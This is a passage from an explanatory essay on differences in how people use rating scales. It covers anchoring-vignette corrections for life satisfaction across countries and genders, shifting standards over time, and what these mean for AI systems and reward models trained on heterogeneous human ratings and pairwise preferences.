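After correction, the Netherlands replaced Denmark as the highest-ranked of the ten countries, and the Czech Republic replaced Italy as the lowest. The gap between Danes and Italians shrank from 1.08 to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and the French moved ahead of the Danes.

The thresholds account for much of the original difference. If everyone had used the Danish thresholds, over 95% of respondents in every country would have called themselves satisfied or very satisfied. With the Italian thresholds, the share among Poles would have dropped from about 96% to 60%. A developer who used the raw answers to find where older people most needed help could easily have mistaken Italians' higher standards for unhappiness.

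### Women, men and the same six strangers

Women around the world report slightly higher life satisfaction than men on average, although they tend to have less education, lower incomes and worse self-reported health. *Reversing the gender gap in happiness* (Montgomery, 2022) uses vignettes from 102 countries to correct for differences in how men and women use the response scale. After this correction, women's average life satisfaction is lower than men's.

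Gallup, the polling company that supplied the data, describes the pattern behind this result in *Research Demystifies the Gender Gap in Life Satisfaction*. Each respondent rated six invented people, and women rated all six higher than men did, whether the person described was a man or a woman. These differences were about as large as the gap between women's and men's ratings of their own lives.

The gaps are small. Montgomery gave figures on the World Bank's development blog from an earlier version of the study, which had about 46,000 respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, women averaged 2.98 and men 2.95. The correction turned women's lead of 0.03 into a deficit of about 0.015.

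Vignette corrections do not always reverse the gap between women and men. Among the older Europeans whom Angelini and colleagues studied, women were 0.16 standard deviations ahead of similar men before correction and 0.13 ahead afterwards. *Two paradoxes in women's well-being* (Kaiser, Muggleton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and finds that vignette corrections often reduced women's advantage, but that there is no consensus on what causes it.

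Their own analysis of Gallup data from 2006 to 2023 suggests that no single explanation will fit every country. Worldwide, women rated their lives 0.16 points higher than men did on a scale from 0 to 10, but they also reported more worry, sadness, stress and anger. Both differences were statistically significant in only 59 of 164 countries. In about 18% of countries, women rated their lives significantly lower than men did.

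*The Gender Well-being Gap* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2023) compared women and men on 55 measures. Women scored higher on all 18 negative measures, such as loneliness and depression, and lower on 34 of the 37 positive ones, including calm and cheerfulness. Yet on broad questions about happiness and life satisfaction, they scored the same as men or higher. A general habit among women of choosing high numbers can't explain this, because it would also have raised their scores for calm and cheerfulness.

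Blanchflower and Bryson suggest that women may start from a different reference point when they answer the broad questions. Montgomery's result fits that suggestion, because respondents rated the invented people on a broad question about life. But it could also mean that women are kinder when they judge strangers.

### Deaton's objection

The economist Angus Deaton thinks vignettes can't distinguish between these explanations. His *Comment on "Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias"* (2011) responds to a study of disability by Arie Kapteyn, James Smith and Arthur van Soest. Americans and Europeans had rated their own disabilities similarly, but Americans were less willing to describe the people in the vignettes as disabled. Kapteyn and his colleagues inferred that Americans also applied this stricter standard to themselves, so disability must be worse in the United States.

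Deaton thought it equally plausible that Americans were tough only on other people. In that case, their reports about themselves would be accurate, and disability would be equally common in both places. The method doesn't require assuming that self-reports are comparable across countries, but it does require assuming that empathy is comparable. Deaton wrote, "I see no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other."

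He also doubted that people all perceive the same description in the same way. After his hip replacement, he became much more sympathetic to other people's joint pain. Someone like him might now think Carry's arthritis spoils her life more than he would have thought before the operation. Benjamin and colleagues warn that respondents may also fill in missing details from their own lives. Someone with a good hospital nearby, for example, might assume that John's heart problems are under control.

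*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide on King's website, replies that the correction can help without being perfect. If the way people use the scale raises their answers about themselves by s and their vignette ratings by v, the correction changes the error in their answers from s to s − v. This error is smaller whenever v has the same sign as s and is less than twice as large. The guide argues that s and v will normally be similar because the same person, with the same biases, gives both ratings.

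This is a reasonable defence where self-reports are badly distorted, as they were for eyesight. But in Deaton's alternative reading s is zero, so subtracting v adds an error to accurate answers. The size of the error depends on how much of the difference in vignette ratings also affects people's answers about themselves. If that share is 100%, the full correction is right, and if it is zero, the raw answers are right. Assuming the gap changes in proportion to the share, we can calculate the share at which each ranking reverses.

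| Who is ahead before correction | Gap before | Gap after full correction | Share at which the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danes over Italians | 1.08 | 0.13 | None |
| Danes over Dutch | 0.50 | −0.41 | 55% |
| Czechs over Italians | 0.21 | −0.37 | 36% |
| Women over men, worldwide | 0.03 | −0.015 | 67% |

The first three rows are in standard deviations and the last is in points on the five-point scale. Danes are at least level with similar Italians in these estimates whatever the share is, but the size of their lead is very uncertain. The ranking of women and men is much less secure. If more than a third of the difference in vignette ratings comes from women's sympathy for strangers, women are still ahead. Deaton cites research on whether women are more empathetic than men, but knew of none on differences in empathy between countries.

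### Tests of the two assumptions

Researchers can test parts of the method. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) proposes a test of vignette equivalence that uses the distance between two invented people. If all respondents understand each person's state in the same way, the perceived distance between the two shouldn't depend on who is reading. Suppose educated respondents see a large difference between John and Carry and less educated respondents see a small one, even after the model adjusts for their different thresholds. The two groups must then have different ideas of at least one of the invented people.

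Testing response consistency requires objective measures of the respondents themselves. With good enough measures, researchers can work out people's thresholds from their self-ratings alone and check whether the vignettes produce the same thresholds. Bago d'Uva and colleagues tried both tests on older people in England who had rated their cognition and physical functioning. They rejected both assumptions in both domains. A weaker test that made fewer assumptions did not reject response consistency for cognition.

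These results are discouraging because health should be an easier subject than life satisfaction. Respondents can at least agree on what walking up a flight of stairs involves. Many surveys adopted vignettes that had not been formally tested for either assumption, as Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*.

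When Angelini and colleagues tested their vignettes, about 92% of respondents gave ratings consistent with Carry being more satisfied than John, and the figure was close to 90% or higher in every country. This is weak evidence that respondents understood the vignettes the same way, since they could agree on who is better off while imagining very different lives.

A more informative check was to estimate the model separately for Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries. The estimated distances between John and Carry were reassuringly similar, at 1.02, 1.10 and 1.12. But this kind of test, from Bago d'Uva and colleagues, can't detect a shift that affects both vignettes equally. If the French see John and Carry as each half a unit worse off than the Danes see them, the distance between the two doesn't change, and the model wrongly counts the French view of widowhood as a high French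 threshold.

To test response consistency, Angelini and colleagues looked for respondents who resembled the invented people. Among men aged 65 to 75, the correlation between ratings of John and ratings of their own lives was only 0.09. It rose to 0.80 as the researchers narrowed the group to widowed, non-working grandfathers of about John's age and means. This is close to a test that Deaton had suggested, but the final group was very small. A high correlation also can't rule out a constant difference, since the correlation would be 1 even if every one of these men rated himself exactly one category above John.

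### How the choice of vignettes changes the answer

Even if both assumptions hold, the result can depend on which invented people a survey describes. Suppose the researchers replace Lena with Maya, who has a job she loves and a happy family. Ana rates Maya 8. If Ben stretched the scale as he usually does, he would rate Maya well above 10, but the scale stops at 10, so that is the rating he gives.

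With Omar at 0 and Maya at 1, Ana's wellbeing under policy A is 0.6 and Ben's is about 0.43, for a total of 1.03. Under policy B they have 0.2 and 0.86, for a total of 1.06. Policy B is now better, although it was worse when the correction used Lena, and neither Ana nor Ben has changed any answers. The ranking changes because Ben can't rate Maya above 10, so using her vignette underestimates his stretcher in the part of the scale where his own answers fall.

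A vignette about someone far better or worse off than everyone in the survey is of little use, because nearly all respondents will give it the same rating. King and colleagues therefore recommend vignettes close to respondents' own levels. They usually used five to seven, but report that two or three well-placed ones provide much of the benefit.

John and Carry were probably not ideal vignettes for Europe, where life satisfaction was high. Angelini and colleagues' estimates imply that only about 2% of typical French or Dutch respondents would call Carry very satisfied, and almost none would say so of John. The two vignettes therefore provide little direct evidence about where these respondents draw the line between "satisfied" and "very satisfied". The model's estimate of that line depends mostly on people's answers about themselves and on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. Assumptions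 of this kind make rankings vulnerable to recoding. A third vignette about someone with a very good life would have helped.

### What a corrected ranking could be checked against

Researchers can use an eye chart to show that a correction for self-reported vision works. Angelini and colleagues cite a similar success with drinking, where vignettes brought people's descriptions of their habits closer to the number of drinks they consumed. Life satisfaction has no equivalent measurement. If it did, a developer would use that measurement as the target instead of self-reports.

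Angelini and colleagues instead compared their ranking with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and national income. The rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.90 after correction. This is encouraging, but using the index as the standard assumes that people in more developed countries are more satisfied. Eight of the ten countries also scored between 0.940 and 0.958 on the index, so most of the ranking depended on tiny differences.

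External evidence can also point in opposite directions. Montgomery's correction seems plausible because women have lower incomes, less education and worse self-reported health. But Blanchflower and Bryson point out that men die younger and are more likely to die from suicide or drug overdoses. Someone who started from the mortality figures might think the uncorrected answers ranked men and women correctly.

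Behaviour may offer a better check, because it doesn't depend on a researcher's expectations about who ought to be satisfied. Earlier research found that people's satisfaction ratings help to predict whether they will leave a home, partner or job. If correction removes differences in scale use, the corrected ratings should predict these decisions better than the raw ones when researchers combine data from several countries. The test would not be conclusive, because leaving a job is also harder in some countries than in others.

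### What an AI system would do differently

Suppose a company wants its assistant to offer extra human support in the country where its older users are least satisfied, after allowing for their circumstances. It would choose Italy based on the uncorrected estimates from Angelini and colleagues, and the Czech Republic based on the corrected ones. The two countries switch order if at least 36% of the difference in vignette ratings also affects people's answers about themselves. The company would need evidence about that share before relying on either choice.

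When a system compares policies for the same users, the width of the categories matters more than how high people tend to answer. In the corrected model, the "satisfied" category is about 1.58 units wide for a typical Belgian and 2.26 for a typical Dutch person. Moving someone from the bottom of this category to "very satisfied" therefore takes an improvement about 1.4 times as large in the Netherlands as in Belgium. A system that maximises raw answers counts either change as one point, so it would favour the Belgian, who needs the smaller improvement. A system that uses corrected scores would count the Dutch person's gain as larger. However, the size of this adjustment is doubtful because it depends on the upper threshold, and the John and Carry vignettes provide little information about it.

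Correcting for nationality would not account for differences in how two Belgians use the scale. The system could correct for those only if each user rated some vignettes. An assistant could choose the vignettes one at a time, describing someone better off after a low rating and someone worse off after a high one, until it found invented people just above and below the user's own level. According to the guide on King's website, such adaptive surveys are promising but would require a new statistical method.

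A more cautious developer could use vignettes to identify comparisons that the raw scores can't support, without trying to correct the scores. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for crossnational incomparability of survey measures* uses them this way on political surveys in nine European countries, to identify where people use a scale differently from people elsewhere. An AI developer could compare each pair of policies using both raw and fully corrected scores. If the two agree, as they do on whether Danes are at least as satisfied as similar Italians, the system could act on the result even if Deaton is partly right. The developer would leave policies unranked when the scores disagree, as they do on policies A and B for Ana and Ben.

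## Scales that shift over time

Vignettes show how Ana uses the scale on the day she rates them. A system that learns from her reports over a year also needs a 6 in December to mean the same level of wellbeing as a 6 in January. If her standards change, her answers can stay the same while her life improves, or rise while it gets worse.

### Three explanations for the same answers

Suppose Ana answers 6 and then gets an AI assistant that takes over the most tedious part of her job. A month later she answers 8, but after a year she is back at 6. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) distinguishes three processes that could have caused the drop.

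One possibility is adaptation. The relief has worn off, and Ana is no more satisfied than she was at the start. Another is rescaling, which Fabian calls scale norming. Ana is still as satisfied as when she answered 8, but she now knows how good work can be and would have to be more satisfied to answer 8 again. A third is a changed reference point. Knowing how good work can be raises her standard for an 8 and also makes her less content with the work she has. The table's values are in points on her original scale.

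| Explanation | Wellbeing at the start | After a month | After a year | Rise in her standard | Answer after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changed reference point | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Rescaling | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Ana answers 6, 8 and 6 whether the assistant's lasting benefit is zero, one or two points. Surveying her every week wouldn't help identify the right explanation, since her weekly answers could also be the same in all three cases.

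Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the difference by where people's standards enter the formula. In the notation used here,

feelings change: report = R(w(life, standards))

only the scale changes: report = R(w(life), standards).

They group adaptation and changed reference points as the "hedonic treadmill", and say that no study has yet separated the treadmill from rescaling.

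Fabian uses a model by the economists Fleurbaey and Blanchet to explain how a person's scale could shift. Someone answering a life satisfaction question has to decide which parts of life count, rank the lives they can imagine, and fit that ranking onto a scale with a fixed top and bottom. Any of these steps can turn out differently the next time they answer. A shopkeeper might think about her business at the end of the financial year and her family at Christmas. Because the top is fixed, a person whose life keeps improving may also answer 8 every year to leave room for something better.

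New Zealand's visa lottery for Tongans provides a real example. Two to five years after the draw, researchers asked applicants to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the rich. The winners who had migrated typically had much higher real incomes, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. But when the researchers asked these migrants where they had stood in Tonga, they chose a position 0.75 steps below their present one. They seem to have known that they were better off, even though comparing the two groups' current answers showed no gain.

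### Correcting reports with memories

Prati and Senik apply the same idea to a puzzle that the economist Richard Easterlin described in 1974. Richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, but a country's average reported happiness hardly rises as it grows richer.

From 1959, pollsters asked Americans to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life, and to rate their lives of five years earlier. Because respondents gave both answers on the same day, they presumably used the same scale for both. The average rating of current life was 6.59 in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but people interviewed in 1964 rated their lives of five years earlier at only 5.92 on average. Either they remembered 1959 as worse than it had been, or their standards had risen, so that a life rated 6.59 in 1959 would have been rated only 5.92 in 1964.

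To find out how much of the gap was faulty memory, Prati and Senik looked at an interval too short for standards to change much. In January 2024, they had 1,647 Americans rate their lives and then, two weeks later, recall how their lives had been two weeks before. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points too low on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.17. Prati and Senik assume that the average error is the same over five years, which gives

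rise in wellbeing = answer now − (remembered answer + 0.12).

Between 1959 and 1964, wellbeing therefore rose by 6.81 − 6.04 = 0.77 points, while the average report rose by only 0.22.

Prati and Senik chained nine such steps, up to 2004–2008. The average report rose from 6.59 to 7.11, and even that small rise may be an artefact, because it coincided with switches between surveys. Corrected wellbeing, in points on the 1959 scale, rose from 6.59 to 12.68 if the whole scale moved up without changing length, or to 17.21 if the bottom stayed where it was and the scale stretched. On either assumption, American wellbeing rose substantially, roughly in line with national income and broader measures of human development.

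The correction can also lower the reports. Ukrainians' raw average was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after the Russian invasion. But in 2023 they remembered their lives five years earlier as a 6.56, and the corrected average for 2023 is between 2.66 and 3.26. In France, the raw reports for 2020 were among the highest on record despite the lockdowns, but the corrected series shows a fall.

People notice their standards changing. When Prati and Senik asked Americans about the best possible life, 42% said their idea of it was higher than five years earlier, 20% said it was lower and 38% saw no change. About half saw no change in their idea of the worst possible life. These answers fit a stretching scale better than one that moves up as a whole.

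Prati and Senik think the true change in American happiness is probably somewhere between the raw series and their corrected one, which shows happiness more than doubling. The corrected series is accurate only if all the change in standards was rescaling, and the raw series only if none of it was.

### How far to trust the memories

The result depends heavily on the assumption about memory, because any error in it enters the chain nine times. If people's recollections over five years were too low by about 0.74 points instead of 0.12, the corrected rise would be no larger than the raw one. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6 and still found that wellbeing rose. At 0.6, the rise in the version without stretching shrinks from about 6.1 points to 1.8. One step relies on a 1998 poll for which only averages survive. The paper gives these as 7.10 and 5.70 but lists the difference as 0.40 instead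 of 1.40. If 0.40 is right, the final score is a point lower.

To test the assumption, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their monthly income from one and two years earlier, and compared the answers with what those people had reported at the time. The average error was the same for both intervals. This evidence is useful but limited, because the test went back only two years, not five, and people's present mood probably affects their memory of a salary less than their memory of how satisfied they were.

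Prati and Senik's earlier study, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, used surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries. It found that happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overstated how much theirs had got worse. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), a working-paper version, gives figures for British people who chose the same number on a scale from 1 to 7 two years running. A typical woman who answered 6 both times had a 34% chance of saying she was more satisfied than a year before, and a 4.5% chance of saying she was less satisfied. For a similar woman who answered 3 both times, these chances were almost exactly reversed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?* quotes Prati and Senik describing "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better".

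This is a problem for the later study. Most Americans placed themselves well above the middle of the ladder, so they would tend to remember the past as worse than it was. Ukrainians in 2023 averaged below the middle and might remember it as better than it was. In both cases the memory error would push the corrected figures in the direction they moved, and adding a constant 0.12 can't remove an error that changes sign with people's mood. The working paper also assumed that people's scales were stable, so it attributed the gap between past answers and memories of them to faulty memory. Six years later, the same authors attributed most of such a gap to rescaling.

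Fabian describes an experiment that shows how badly the correction could mislead. Students took a study skills course that did not improve their skills. Those who rated themselves 6 out of 10 at the end remembered starting at 4, because they assumed the course had helped. If they had also rated themselves 6 at the start, the formula would credit the useless course with a gain of nearly two points. The Tongan migrants' answers follow the same pattern, but their incomes confirm that they really were better off.

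Prati and Senik offer some evidence that their measure reflects more than such assumptions. In a British panel of 990 people, events such as a new job or the birth of a child explained about 3% of the variation in raw changes in satisfaction and 10% to 11% of the variation in corrected ones. However, if the scale is assumed not to stretch, the corrected change is just today's answer minus today's memory of past satisfaction, and the previous year's answer drops out. People who infer that they must have been less happy before a new job would therefore produce the same correlation. Later decisions provide stronger evidence. In German data from the 1980s, corrected changes predicted who would marry or have a child the following year better than raw changes did.

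Fabian tried to get around memory errors by asking for the same memory in two forms. He had 278 master's students and a representative sample of 1,050 Australians draw a line showing their life satisfaction over ten years. They also gave the number they would have chosen ten years ago and the number they would choose now. Poor memory should distort the line and the numbers equally, so a mismatch between them points to rescaling. About 13.6% of people gave mismatched answers, such as a steeply rising line with no change in the numbers. For more than half of these people, the line and the numbers moved in opposite directions, which Fabian accepts could also be due to carelessness.

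Other evidence suggests that rescaling is real but usually modest. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2022) uses British people's memories to test whether their scales stay stable. Whatever changes people's satisfaction tends to move their standards in the same direction, so raw reports understate the effect. Unemployment and widowhood have particularly strong effects on how people use the scale, but the shifts were generally too small to change the sign or statistical significance of Kaiser's estimates. Fabian cites a review of 19 studies of patients' quality of life, which found that rescaling was common but mostly small.

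In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) uses the effects of life events, rather than people's memories, to estimate how much the scale has stretched. If a scale stretches, an event that does the same harm as before will lower people's answers by fewer points. In German data from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five events, including unemployment and the death of a spouse, fell by about 35%. If the events affected wellbeing as much at the end as at the beginning, each point came to represent about 1 / 0.65 = 1.5 times as much wellbeing. Harrison accounts for changes in how common each event was, but losing a job may also have become less painful. The method also can't detect a scale that moves up without stretching.

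### What a learning system would get wrong

A system that judges its policies by reports a year later may abandon one that works. If Ana has rescaled her answers, her assistant still raises her wellbeing by two points, but her answers are no higher than before she had it, so the system will withdraw the assistant if running it costs money. Judging policies after a month would avoid this mistake but would favour novelties whose benefits fade. The system cannot tell these cases apart from the reports, because adaptation and rescaling produce the same answers.

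The opposite mistake is to keep a policy that lowers expectations. Suppose one assistant teaches users new skills, which raises both their wellbeing and their standards by 1 point. Another often reminds them that most people have it worse. Their standards drop by 1 point, and their wellbeing drops by 0.5 because they stop trying to fix their problems. Reported wellbeing stays flat under the first assistant and rises by 0.5 under the second, so the system chooses the second. Judging by the Ukrainian figures, falling standards can hide a much larger loss than this.

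Lower standards can sometimes benefit people. Fabian's example of a changed reference point is someone who practises gratitude during a lockdown and feels better. Part of the rise in that person's reported wellbeing is then a real improvement. But a system trained on these reports gets the same reward whether users feel better or only give the same level of wellbeing a higher score.

Rescaling can also affect who gets help. Prati and Senik found that older adults were less likely than younger ones to say their standards had changed. If younger users adjust their scales faster as their lives improve, a system that maximises long-run reports will underestimate how much it helps them and direct more of its effort to older users.

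### Comparing people with themselves

Economists often deal with differences in scale use by subtracting each person's own average from their answers, so that habitually high and low answerers count alike. This removes only what stays fixed. Ignoring stretchers, let a_i be person i's shifter and k_it the amount by which their standard has risen by time t:

r_it = w_it + a_i − k_it.

Subtracting the person's averages over time gives

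r_it − average r_i = (w_it − average w_i) − (k_it − average k_i).

Subtracting each person's average answer removes a fixed shifter but not a standard that changes over time. If Ana's wellbeing is 5, 6 and 7 in three successive years, her shifter adds 1 to each answer, and her rising standard lowers her answers by 0, 1 and 2, she answers 6 every time. Subtracting her average then leaves 0 each year, even though her wellbeing rose by two points. Cubí-Mollá and Yaman, in *A fixed effects ordered choice model with flexible thresholds*, therefore model fixed personal differences in scale use separately from shifts over time.

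Randomly assigning users to two policies solves part of the problem. If everyone's standards rise because the country is getting richer, the rise affects both groups equally and cancels out when the groups are compared. Random assignment doesn't correct for a rise in standards that one of the policies causes.

Memories are more useful in such an experiment than in a comparison across decades. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally well off beforehand, so they should give the same average rating when they look back on their wellbeing before the experiment. If they don't, a policy has changed either their scale or their memory. Suppose users under a new policy report the same current satisfaction as the others but remember their past as 0.5 points worse. If the gap is all memory error, the policy has had no effect, and if it is all a shift in the scale, the policy has raised wellbeing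 by 0.5 points. The developer can keep the policy in either case. But if users under the new policy report 0.3 points more satisfaction and remember their past as 0.6 points better, the true effect could be anywhere from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 0.3, and the developer can't tell from the reports whether to keep the policy.

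## Scale use in the ratings that train AI models

People who rate AI models' answers use scales differently too. Much of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. It contains conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with various language models and rated the models' answers from 0 to 100. Each participant has a persistent identifier, so researchers can compare how different people use the scale. Developers usually train reward models without taking into account who gave which rating.

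### A separate line for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's feedback, then gives each rater a personal straight line:

rating = a_j + b_j × the reward model's score + error.

Here a_j and b_j are rater j's shifter and stretcher, applied to the predicted quality of an answer instead of to wellbeing. Some participants gave as few as six ratings, and a line fitted to six points is mostly noise. Raj therefore pulls each person's estimates towards the average rater's, a technique called empirical-Bayes shrinkage:

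estimate used = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average estimate, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

In this formula, τ² is how much raters really differ and V is the uncertainty in this rater's own estimate. If Ana seems to rate 12 points higher than average and τ² equals V, ω is 0.5 and PEBS estimates her shifter as 6. As she rates more answers, V shrinks and the estimate moves towards 12.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting ratings that had played no part in fitting the lines.

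| Prediction method | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The reward model's scores alone | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS cuts the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone, or by 5.88% when predicting ratings from a conversation it has no data on. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, the reduction was 9.66%. These gains are modest, since the typical error in PRISM is still over 23 points.

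Most of the gain in PRISM comes from correcting for shifters. That correction alone reduces the error by 7.46%, while correcting only for stretchers reduces it by 0.74%. (In PluriHarms, either correction alone made the predictions worse.) Raj's estimates imply that shifters have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points, somewhat more than Benjamin and colleagues found in Americans' survey answers. In both studies, these habits are largely individual. Of the six characteristics Raj examined, including age, education and region, only gender had a detectable relationship with shifters, and it explained less than 2% of their variance.

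The correction made predictions worse for 28% of the raters, and it needs about five ratings per person before it beats a single line. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups tend to give fewer ratings, the method will pull their estimates most strongly towards the average.

PEBS predicts the rating a person will give, including the effect of how they use the scale, so a system that maximised these predictions would still favour people with large stretchers. To make ratings comparable, the developer would have to reverse the correction by subtracting each person's shifter from their rating and dividing the result by their stretcher.

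Even then, the shifter may capture more than how a person uses the scale. Suppose an assistant writes clumsily in Ben's language, the reward model's scores don't reflect this, and Ben rates its answers 10 points lower than other people rate answers with the same score. PEBS would treat the 10 points as Ben's way of using the scale, and reversing the shift would erase the evidence that he gets a worse service. PRISM can't rule this out, because participants had their own conversations and so mostly rated different answers. PluriHarms comes closer to a set of calibration questions, because its raters judged the same prompts, but they may genuinely disagree about how harmful a prompt is.

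The correction doesn't change which answer scores highest for one person, as long as that person's line slopes upwards. PEBS and the single line therefore each picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs.

### When a straight line is not enough

A correction that uses a shifter and a stretcher treats every step on a person's scale alike. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) found differences that such a correction would miss. They used a dataset in which people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated AI-generated images from 0 ("not harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). Expert raters had classified the same images as safe or unsafe by following written guidelines.

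The researchers measured how well each group's ratings separated unsafe images from safe ones, and whether experts were more likely to call an image unsafe with each step up the group's scale. Latinx and East Asian groups separated the images about as well as other groups did, but their individual steps were the least informative. Among East Asian raters, for example, experts were not consistently more likely to call an image unsafe when its most common rating was 3 than when it was 1. A reward model that treats those two ratings like any other two would learn a difference that hardly exists by the experts' standard.

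The result depends heavily on the standard of comparison. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd instead of with the experts, Black raters' groups scored lowest on both measures. They suggest that the crowd as a whole may not perceive harm as historically marginalised groups do, whereas the experts' guidelines may have covered those groups' concerns. A low score can therefore mean that a group uses the rating scale differently or sees different harms. Vignette ratings have the same ambiguity. Mishra and colleagues say developers should not use these measures to exclude groups.

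Raters' scales differ most visibly when raters choose their own. For *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate video clips of simulated robots reaching for a target or hopping forward. The raters chose how many levels to use and could add a lower one if a clip was worse than any they had seen so far. They ended up with between 4 and 12 levels. The researchers released the ratings with a warning that comparing raw values across raters may be inappropriate without normalisation or a model of how the scales differ.

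Their own training method doesn't require such a comparison. It takes one clip from each of a person's levels and trains the reward model to put the clips in the same order, so it doesn't matter how far apart the levels are. They trained a separate reward model for each participant. This worked well for teaching a robot to satisfy one person, but a chatbot company that trains one model for everybody has to combine different people's ratings.

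### Choosing between two answers

Developers often avoid numerical scales altogether by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The standard model of such choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, can be written with a separate consistency for each person:

P(person i chooses A over B) = σ(β_i × (u_A − u_B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here u_A and u_B are how good the answers are for the person, and β_i is how consistently the person chooses the better one. If the two answers are equally good, the probability is 50%. If β_i times the gap between u_A and u_B is 2, it is 88%. Ordinary training sets β_i to 1 for everyone and assumes everyone shares the same u's.

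Pairwise choices remove shifters, the differences in how high or low people rate everything. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind this kind of training, that only differences in reward can be recovered from the data, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change the probability of any choice. Someone who thinks all the answers are wonderful can therefore make the same choices as someone who thinks they are all mediocre.

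The problem of stretchers also arises when people choose between two options. Suppose Ana chooses A over B 88% of the time. The gap between them may be 2 for her with a β of 1, 1 with a β of 2, or 4 with a β of 0.5. Asking her a hundred more times would give a more precise estimate of the gap multiplied by β, but would not separate the two. She may choose consistently because she cares a lot about the difference, or because she is attentive even though she barely cares.

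Pooling people's choices unintentionally gives more weight to those who choose more consistently. Suppose answer A is better for Ana by 1 unit and answer B is better for Ben by 1 unit, so neither is better overall. Ana rates carefully, so her consistency parameter β is 3 and she picks A 95% of the time. Ben is in a hurry, so his β is 0.5 and he picks B only 62% of the time. If they make equally many comparisons, A wins 67% of them, and the reward model gives A the higher score.

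For small gaps, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, which gives

share of choices for A − 1/2 ≈ (1/4) × average of (β_i × g_i),

where g_i is how much better A is for person i, and is negative if B is better. This is the weighted average from the discussion of stretchers, with consistency as the weight. Larger gaps add a further distortion. Nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time, so a person for whom the choice is a matter of life and death counts little more than a person who is merely certain.

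Giving more weight to consistent raters makes sense when the question has a right answer and consistency comes from expertise. It is harder to defend when the aim is to satisfy users, because it gives less weight to people who are tired or reading in a second language.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, try to estimate consistency from information about the rater. They show that if the whole formula for consistency is unknown, the data can't distinguish it from the reward, so they fix part of the formula in advance, which gives the rewards a unit. They also assume that all raters share one underlying reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it. In their model, a rater who tends to choose the answer with the lower reward counts as inexpert or even adversarial. If most people like long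 answers and Ben prefers short ones, the model would wrongly classify his taste as bad judgement.

A developer could instead use comparisons where the gap is known to be the same for everyone, such as which of two grey circles is darker, using the circles that were used to measure stretchers. Someone who often gets this wrong would get a low β. But the developer would have to assume that people judge circles as carefully as they judge advice about their marriage.

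### Pooled choices as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the training data, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in or which instructions they were following. It proves that a reward model trained on choices pooled across these differences ranks answers by their Borda count, which for pairwise data is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others.

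When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each answer equals the actual one. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answers that win more often must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers.

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant helps school students apply to university in the United States. Most of the students are well off and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The numbers here are invented, and each student always chooses the answer that benefits them more.

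| Answer | Benefit to each of 8 richer students | Benefit to each of 2 poorer students | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Interview tips | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Grant information | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 20% |

The grant information has the highest average benefit, but the reward model ranks it last. The choices show that two students prefer it, but not that it matters ten times as much to them as the essay tips do.

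Numerical ratings would have kept this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical utilities by least squares, the standard method for predicting numbers, learns the average utility of each answer. It would therefore rank the grant information first, which is right only if a 10 from a poor student means as much as ten 1s from rich students. That comparison requires a common unit across people. Choices between answers don't require one, but they discard most of the information about how much each person gains.

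Adding another answer to the comparison can also change how a Borda count orders two existing answers, which violates Arrow's condition that their order depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose six users prefer A to B and B to C, while four prefer B to C and C to A. If A and B are the only answers, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If C is added, which nobody ranks first, A still wins 60% on average, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now gets the higher reward.

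The six users could prevent this by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40%, and A would rank first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in general have such incentives to misreport their preferences.

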